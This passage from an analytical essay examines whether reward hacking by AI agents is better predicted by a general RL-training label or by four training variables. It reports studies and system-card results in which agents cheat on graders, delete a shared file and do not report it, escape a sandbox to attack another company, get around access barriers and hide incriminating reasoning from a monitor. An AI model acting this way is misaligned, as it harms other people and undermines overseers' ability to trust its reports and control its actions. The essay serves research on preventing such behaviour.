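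Changes to the test environment had the largest effect. Thaman moved the grader's files out of reach, required strict output formats, randomized intermediate results and checked each step. Cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models were the same in both conditions, so no fact about their training could have predicted the drop.

Models also cheat more when other agents around them cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of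 agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results limit how well either the label or the four variables can predict cheating. Both describe training, but the same trained model can cheat in almost none of its runs or nearly all of them, depending on the environment it runs in. Comparing the two predictors fairly requires testing models under the same conditions.

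### One label, from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with results for 20 recent models. The tracker measures cheating as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

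| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom is too large for that.

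If all these models went through RL, the label can't account for it either. The developer's documents confirm that the models at the top did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through RL, and OpenAI named RL among the "big bets" behind the model when it launched. The evidence on the models at the bottom is less direct. Google and xAI both described large RL runs for earlier models, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, and it would be surprising if the successors had not used RL.

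Model size doesn't obviously explain the spread. In Thaman's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's lighter line of models, cheated less than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.8% against 4.6%), even though a weaker model may cheat because it can't do the job.

### What OpenAI changed

The system card also lets us compare two models that OpenAI trained with RL, GPT-5.6 Sol and its replacement, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave both a set of new tests.

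The most striking test followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark broke out of their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI took the benchmark's hardest problems, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. It then planted a second string that was easier to reach but off limits in the surrounding test equipment. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

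In another test, an agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office software, Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%.

In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but part of that improvement could be concealment. The monitor that raises these flags reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Concealment explains the planted-target result less well, because that result depends on what the model did. OpenAI also cautions that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and that seeing no attacks in one test doesn't mean Astra would respect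 every boundary.

Two of the four variables can partly explain the improvement. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data, which shapes the prior, to the grading of its responses during RL, which is the source of the reward. OpenAI also penalizes cheating on other tasks during training but did not train the model on planted targets, so what Astra learned from those penalties seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar situation.

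This is an explanation after the fact, though. The card's description of training omits episode lengths, the number of updates and any measure of how far RL moved the model. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell which changes mattered.

The published record supports even less for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Without seeing the test results, nobody could have used the variables to rank Gray Swan's 20 models from the developers' disclosures. NVIDIA discloses the most, including its environments, batch sizes and stage of longer software tasks. Yet it had a model among the worst performers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Even an unusually detailed report doesn't make the result easy to foresee, because developers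 rarely know and write down whether an agent could tamper with a particular checker.

### Five training schemes

The difference between the two approaches is easier to see in individual training schemes than in commercial models, which combine several schemes. The table scores five schemes on the four variables. Forecasts that differ from the label's are in bold.

| Training scheme | Source of the reward | Episode horizon | Optimization strength | Distance from the prior | Forecast from the label | Forecast from the variables |
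|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Recorded text | One token | Very high for prediction, none for results | Not applicable, since this stage creates the prior | Mild | Mild |
| SFT on filtered model outputs | The filter, plus whatever rewarded the model that wrote the outputs | One token for the student, a whole task for the filter | Low for one round, high for many | Small for a model's own outputs, often larger for another's | Mild | **Copies any exploit that passes the filter, more often with each round** |
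| RLHF with a KL penalty | Learned reward model | One reply | Moderate | Small if the penalty is large relative to the rewards | Seeks loopholes | **Flattery and padding, but few exploits that need several steps** |
| Short-task RLVR | Program | One answer | High | Moderate, sometimes less than SFT | Seeks loopholes | **Honest with a sound checker, exploitative if one trick works on many tasks** |
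| Long-task agentic RL | Program, often within the agent's reach | Tens to hundreds of tool calls | High | Potentially large | Seeks loopholes | Seeks loopholes, including ones that need preparation |

The four variables and the label lead to the same predictions for the first and last rows, which are the cases people usually have in mind when they contrast imitation with RL.

In short-task RLVR, the evidence clearly favours the variables. When Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same puzzles, only the copy with the weaker checker learned to exploit it. The evidence from filtered SFT is less direct. The coding agent's drift towards editing tests rests on an assumption of perfect imitation, but Williams and colleagues saw manipulation in preliminary experiments with a model that imitated its own best-rated outputs.

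In the RLHF row, the label comes closer to matching the variables. A supporter of the label can reasonably count flattery as a loophole, in which case the label correctly predicted that something would go wrong. The variables also predict what would go wrong and how elaborate it could get.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the label. The forecast "honest with a sound checker" is hard to get wrong, because if the model cheats, anyone can inspect the checker again and find that it was unsound. The label gives the same forecast for every RL run, so it can be shown to be wrong. A fair test would need numerical values for the four variables, measured before training. The SimHack simulator comes closest so far, but it needs earlier runs with the same loophole and doesn't use the four variables as such. With only 13 or 20 models to explain, four variables could also fit the results quite well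 by luck.

### If the variables all rise together

A forecaster who accepts the variables might still not need them. As developers put more effort into agentic RL, episodes get longer, training applies more optimization, models move further from their priors, and more of the reward comes from programs running in environments that the agent can modify. If all four rise together, knowing that a model was "trained with a lot of agentic RL" gives a forecaster most of the information that four separate scores would. Thaman's results fit this well, since one distinction explained three quarters of the variance.

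This is the best objection, and it may be correct for models built in roughly the same way at roughly the same time. It works less well across time, because developers can change some of the variables without changing the others. OpenAI emphasized RL in building Astra but also changed how it graded responses, and cheating fell. Someone relying on the amount of RL would have expected it to rise. The objection also addresses only prediction. A developer who wants less cheating needs to know whether to protect the tests, limit the credit earlier steps get for later rewards (as MONA does) or train for less time, and "use less RL" doesn't help with that choice.

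The lack of disclosure is a more practical problem. However good a variable is in theory, it doesn't improve outsiders' forecasts if they can't observe it, whereas anyone can find out whether a model went through RL. For a model that already exists, running a test like Gray Swan's is better than relying on either the variables or the label, but forecasters are concerned with models that nobody can test yet.

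The variables may also fail for a system that never learned from human text, such as the brain-like AGI that Byrnes worries about. Distance from the prior would then mean distance from random behaviour. Every competent policy is very far from random behaviour, and staying close to the prior would no longer keep anything human-like. Measurements of the other variables, such as how many rewards an exploit needs before it takes hold, come almost entirely from pretrained language models. The MONA experiments offer a small piece of evidence that the variables still apply, because their grid-world agents had no text to imitate and the horizon still determined whether they blocked the camera.

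But in Byrnes's scenario, the variables and the label would lead to nearly the same prediction. A system that learns everything by RL over a long lifetime has a long horizon, very strong optimization, and no human prior to stay near. Designers would have only the source of the reward left to get right, and Byrnes thinks that is where the unsolved problem lies.

### The kind of RL and the amount

Participants in a forum discussion considered whether AI would be safer if developers trained models of a given capability with as little RL as possible. One participant argued that the amount of RL matters much less than the kind. They worried mainly about RL on outcomes, which can teach a model to exploit whatever process assigns the reward, and about RL that produces strategies no human understands. They were only slightly concerned about RL in which a person reads the full record of what a model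 did and rates it, because the errors this rewards are mostly things like sycophancy.

This matches the distinction between judging actions and judging results. Later evidence has mostly supported it, though flattery can do real harm when millions of people use the model.

In the same answer, the writer argued that avoiding RL has a downside for safety. To be useful, a model needs some process that selects useful behaviour from everything it could do. Without RL, developers might need a much more capable model to get the same usefulness, and the writer thought that much of the danger comes from capability itself.

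In Byrnes's invented example, a model proves a theorem 1% of the time before RLVR and 30% after. A developer who skips RLVR could also reach about 30% by sampling the earlier model 36 times and letting a checker pick out a correct proof. But that takes 36 times as much computation per question, and the checker is as exploitable as before. If one response in 1,000 fools it, a batch of 36 has a 3.5% chance of containing such a response. Alternatively, the developer could use a larger or better pretrained model that reaches 30% in a single attempt without RL, but that model would probably also be better at many other things, including dangerous ones.

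How much this matters depends on how large the drawback is, which nobody in the discussion tried to estimate, and on what else developers do. The questioner pointed out that if somebody found a way to reach today's capabilities without RL, another developer would probably add RL and get a more capable system. Another participant objected that asking whether RL is dangerous makes little sense without naming the alternative, and preferred a system that reasons in ordinary language and receives its goals the same way. Today's agents already get their tasks in ordinary language, although developers use RL to train them to carry the tasks out.

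The writer of the first answer expected that, without concern for safety, society would use too much of the dangerous kinds of RL and possibly too little of the safer kinds, because making a model bigger is easier than getting the most out of an existing one. Limiting the total amount of RL could worsen the underuse of the safer kinds without solving the overuse of the dangerous ones. So besides losing information, the label could lead a cautious developer to cut the least harmful training.

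### Where the training mix is heading

For several years, it seemed that RL would take over a growing share of training. New evidence suggests that progress in pretraining has sped up again. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many other methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. That is close to Byrnes's view of where current models get their competence.

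Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

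A reply in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. The commenter treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certainly true. If it is right, the fast rate may not last. It would also mean that much of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came from RL and other post-training, and that the balance has since moved back towards imitation.

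The loss figures can't confirm the last part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for the company and noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage that follows. A company could double its spending on RL without changing the curve. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of large investments in both pretraining and RL, so both may be growing, and RL's share could be rising or falling.

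A forecaster who relied on the label might find faster progress in pretraining reassuring, since more of each model's ability would come from imitation. According to the four variables, whether it helps depends on how hard the training problems are. A model with better pretraining solves a given problem honestly more often, so exploits make up a smaller share of its successes. On the very hard bug, the filtered model edits the test 91% of the time. If better pretraining raised the pass rate of repairs from one in a thousand to 30%, and the model still tried to edit the test once in 100 attempts, that share would fall to 3%. But developers have little reason to keep training on problems that a model has nearly mastered. Once they moved on to bugs that the better model repairs only one time in a thousand, the share would return to 91%.
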